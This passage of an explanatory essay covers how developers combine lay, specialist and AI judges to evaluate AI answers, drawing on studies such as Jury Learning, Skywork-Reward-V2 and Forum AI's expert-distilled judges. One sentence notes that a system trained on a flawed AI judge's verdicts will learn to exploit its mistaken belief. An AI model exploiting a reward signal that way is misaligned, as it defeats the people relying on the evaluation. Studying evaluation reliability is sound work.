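If there is no answer key, the developer might ask some judges to assess others. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for how accurate a judge *e* appears to an assessor *j* who is also fallible:

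$$p_{je} = p_j\,p_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e)$$

An assessor who scores a judge by comparing their verdicts measures how often the two agree, whether both are right or both are wrong. If the assessor is right 60% of the time, a specialist who is right 85% of the time appears to be right only 57% of the time, and a lay judge who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 52% of the time. The specialist's weight then falls from 4.3 times the lay judge's to 3.5 times, so four lay judges are enough to overturn the specialist's verdict.

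*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested several methods for combining the judgments of human judges. Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy after a debate, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before it. That improvement was only about three points larger than for single judges, and much of the panels' lead over single judges came from higher accuracy before the debate.

The rule fails when judges share an error, because it counts every vote as new evidence. In the earlier example, lay judges were right 67.5% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on questions about herbal remedies. Their weight should be 0.73 on most questions and −0.85 on the herbal ones, so that a lay verdict of "safe" on a herbal remedy would count as evidence of danger. A single weight of 0.41, based on their average accuracy, is wrong for both. With that weight, five lay judges who all call a herbal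 remedy "safe" would outvote the pharmacist, even though they are repeating one mistake.

On questions of value, there is no accuracy to put into the formula. Using agreement with the majority instead would be worse than ignoring dissenters. A patient who agreed with the majority 40% of the time would get a weight of −0.41, so the developer would count their vote for a blunt warning as a vote for a gentle one.

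### Sending hard cases upward

Specialists can do more good if they see only the cases where others are likely to fail. Jain and colleagues tested the first step of such a system by having lay people judge the sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. Lay people's verdicts replaced the AI's when its confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 of 1,918 sentences, about 15%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, but the gain may be a little smaller on new sentences because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

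They then tried giving people help from the AI on these hard sentences. Showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better still where the AI was right, but clearly worse than without help where it was wrong.

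Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. In the third round of experiments, however, practised people reached 90.3% without help. The evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing people the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep checking whether the help it provides still improves accuracy.

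The system's main weakness is that an AI can be confident and wrong. Jain and colleagues' percentages imply that their AI made about 236 mistakes, but people saw only about 111 of them, among the 280 sentences they were shown. No one saw the other 125, so even specialists who judged all 280 sentences perfectly would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

A developer could also send questions to specialists when lay judges disagree, but this can miss errors that the judges share. Suppose five lay judges vote on each question and a pharmacist reviews every 3–2 split. With the accuracies above, the pharmacist would review 48% of the ordinary questions but only 44% of the herbal ones. On another 53% of the herbal questions, at least four of the five judges would choose the wrong answer, so the pharmacist would never see those questions.

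To catch these mistakes, the developer should also send specialists a random sample of the cases that looked easy. Checking 200 of the sentences on which Jain and colleagues' AI was confident would have turned up about 15 mistakes. If several were about the same subject, the developer could send specialists every question about it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did something similar while building reward models for the company Skywork AI. People carefully checked a small set of comparisons between answers. When the reward model disagreed with their judgement, software picked out up to eight similar comparisons for AI judges to relabel, guided by examples that people had checked. This can find a model's confident mistakes, which a confidence cut-off would miss. The researchers kept 26 million comparisons, and their best model beat existing open reward models on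 seven tests. But at the larger, automatic stage, they kept comparisons without another check when the reward model was confident about them, so a mistake that the model shared with the original label would have survived.

Disputes about values should go to a different group. If patients disagree about the tone of a warning, a pharmacist has no better claim to settle it than they do, so the next step might be a randomly chosen panel of patients with time to deliberate. The panel should be diverse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, which used people and language models as judges, members of a correct minority changed their minds more often than members of a mistaken minority, but the pattern reversed when the panels were diverse.

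Irving and Askell hope that an AI system that recognises a dispute can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or wait while people think. They argue that waiting is usually safe, but not always, such as when a car's brakes fail. A patient who has just taken too many tablets cannot wait for a panel either, so the developer has to decide in advance how the system should respond in such cases.

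### Choosing whose predicted judgements count

A panel cannot meet about every answer, so a developer might use a model to predict what the members would say. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for deciding whether online comments are toxic. Its model predicts how each person in a dataset would label a new comment, rather than combining everyone's labels. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as how many women or conservatives it should have. The software draws people who fit, predicts their labels and combines them. It repeats this with 100 juries to get a stable result.

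Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and the researchers analysed 16 of these. On average, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data and reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen labellers disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37% for the others. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. That error is still large on a scale where a rating of 1 means "slightly toxic".

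For the medicine warning, a developer could reserve seats for people with weak kidneys or poor eyesight, who might otherwise have little influence. But whoever assigns the seats can often choose the outcome. If 80% of kidney patients and 40% of other patients want a blunt warning, a jury of four kidney patients and eight others would favour it by an average of 6.4 votes to 5.6. Replacing two of the kidney patients with other patients would reverse those figures. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, or produce a racist model by choosing racist jurors.

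The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't reveal that screen-reading software skips a warning, and nobody can explain a new risk to them and ask again. The system is therefore useful for seeing who disagrees and how much the mix of people matters, but real patients should decide the cases where changing a few jurors changes the verdict.

### AI judges that copy specialists

Specialists' decisions can also be used to build an AI judge that can handle far more cases than they could. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this for AI answers about the news. It interviewed senior practitioners about how they evaluate such answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other specialists applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. A larger group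 decided the more serious disputes, by majority vote if necessary. The developers then revised the AI judge until its verdicts matched the specialists' as closely as they could get them to.

Goldfarb and colleagues ran two tests on answers they had set aside. One measured how closely two specialists who had not helped write the standards agreed with each other. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, with a target of 0.67. The other compared the AI judge with the final labels. It used an F1 score, which falls when the judge misses cases or raises false alarms, with a target of 0.70.

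| What they judged | Agreement between specialists (alpha) | AI judge against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way an answer leans if it is not neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The specialists narrowly missed the target on political lean. Some of the other results are uncertain too, because each test had only about 100 to 160 items. The range for state control is 0.52 to 0.83, so agreement may be below the target. The F1 scores in the table also give common categories more weight. If every category counts equally, the AI judge's score falls to 0.75 for the type of source and 0.73 for political lean.

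The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges of source quality without the specialists' standards. The judge with the standards agreed well with the specialists about which sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79), while the agents' judges scored 0.03 and 0.30. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model cannot replace expert guidance. The comparison is less conclusive than that, because the agents had no labelled examples, only one round of revision, and no way of knowing how the specialists defined a bad source. A careful group of lay people who wrote down their own definition might also have produced a judge that agreed well with them. To show that the specialists' expertise mattered, the researchers would need to test the judges against something other than the specialists' opinions.

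As in sandwiching, neither test can detect a mistake that the specialists share, because the AI judge is marked correct when it repeats the mistake. If the final labels are right 90% of the time and the judge matches them 90% of the time, its true accuracy on yes-or-no questions could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It will be 82% if where the judge disagrees with the labels is unrelated to where the specialists are wrong.

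Copying also makes a mistake more harmful, because an AI judge applies a pharmacist's outdated belief to every case, not just the cases that pharmacist sees. A system trained on the judge's verdicts will then learn to exploit the belief. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that specialists can agree and still be wrong, that another panel might have set different standards, and that a single final label hides real ambiguity.

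Writing the standards down makes some mistakes easier to correct. An outside pharmacist who reads that the judge accepts a certain maximum dose can object, and the developer can change one line instead of retraining dozens of people. This works only if the developer is willing to reopen the standards. Forum AI fixes them before it starts adjusting the judge. That stops its developers from changing the standards to suit the judge, but a mistake found during the adjustment has to wait to be corrected.

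### Who divides the work, and who can check it?

In all these arrangements, the developer or a company it hires usually decides which questions are factual, whose judgements get more weight, when a case goes to specialists and who sits on the panel. These choices can decide the result even if every judge is honest. Forum AI, for example, had specialists define political neutrality, which is at least partly a question of value. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about where the lines fall, but the public had no part in drawing them.

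Outsiders can object only if they know what the developer chose. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try different ones in a public version of the software. They also suggest something like a Batson challenge, which is used in American courts to object when a lawyer removes jurors for an impermissible reason such as race. A patients' group could use such a challenge to ask why a developer had dropped kidney patients from its panel. For the other arrangements, the developer would need to publish the weights, the rule for sending cases to specialists, and how often the specialists overturned a verdict.

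Test questions have to stay secret, because AI companies could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Forum AI therefore publishes its standards and methods but not its questions. But it also chose the specialists and ran the tests, so outsiders have to take its results on trust. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, and the same argument applies to a company that evaluates its own judge. An independent body could keep a separate set of secret questions and recruit its own specialists to answer them.

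That body could also check a random sample of the developer's verdicts. If it found no mistakes in a sample of 300, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the verdicts were wrong, provided its specialists did not make the same mistakes as the developer. It should therefore include some specialists who trained elsewhere or rely on different reference books. For questions of value, it could ask a new sample of patients to make the same choice and see whether the result held.

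The hardest choice to check is which questions count as factual, because no test gives the right answer. The independent body could ask separate groups of patients and pharmacists who should decide each question, and publish any differences from how the developer had assigned them. If most patients thought they should decide the tone of a warning and the developer had left it to pharmacists, the developer would at least have to explain why.
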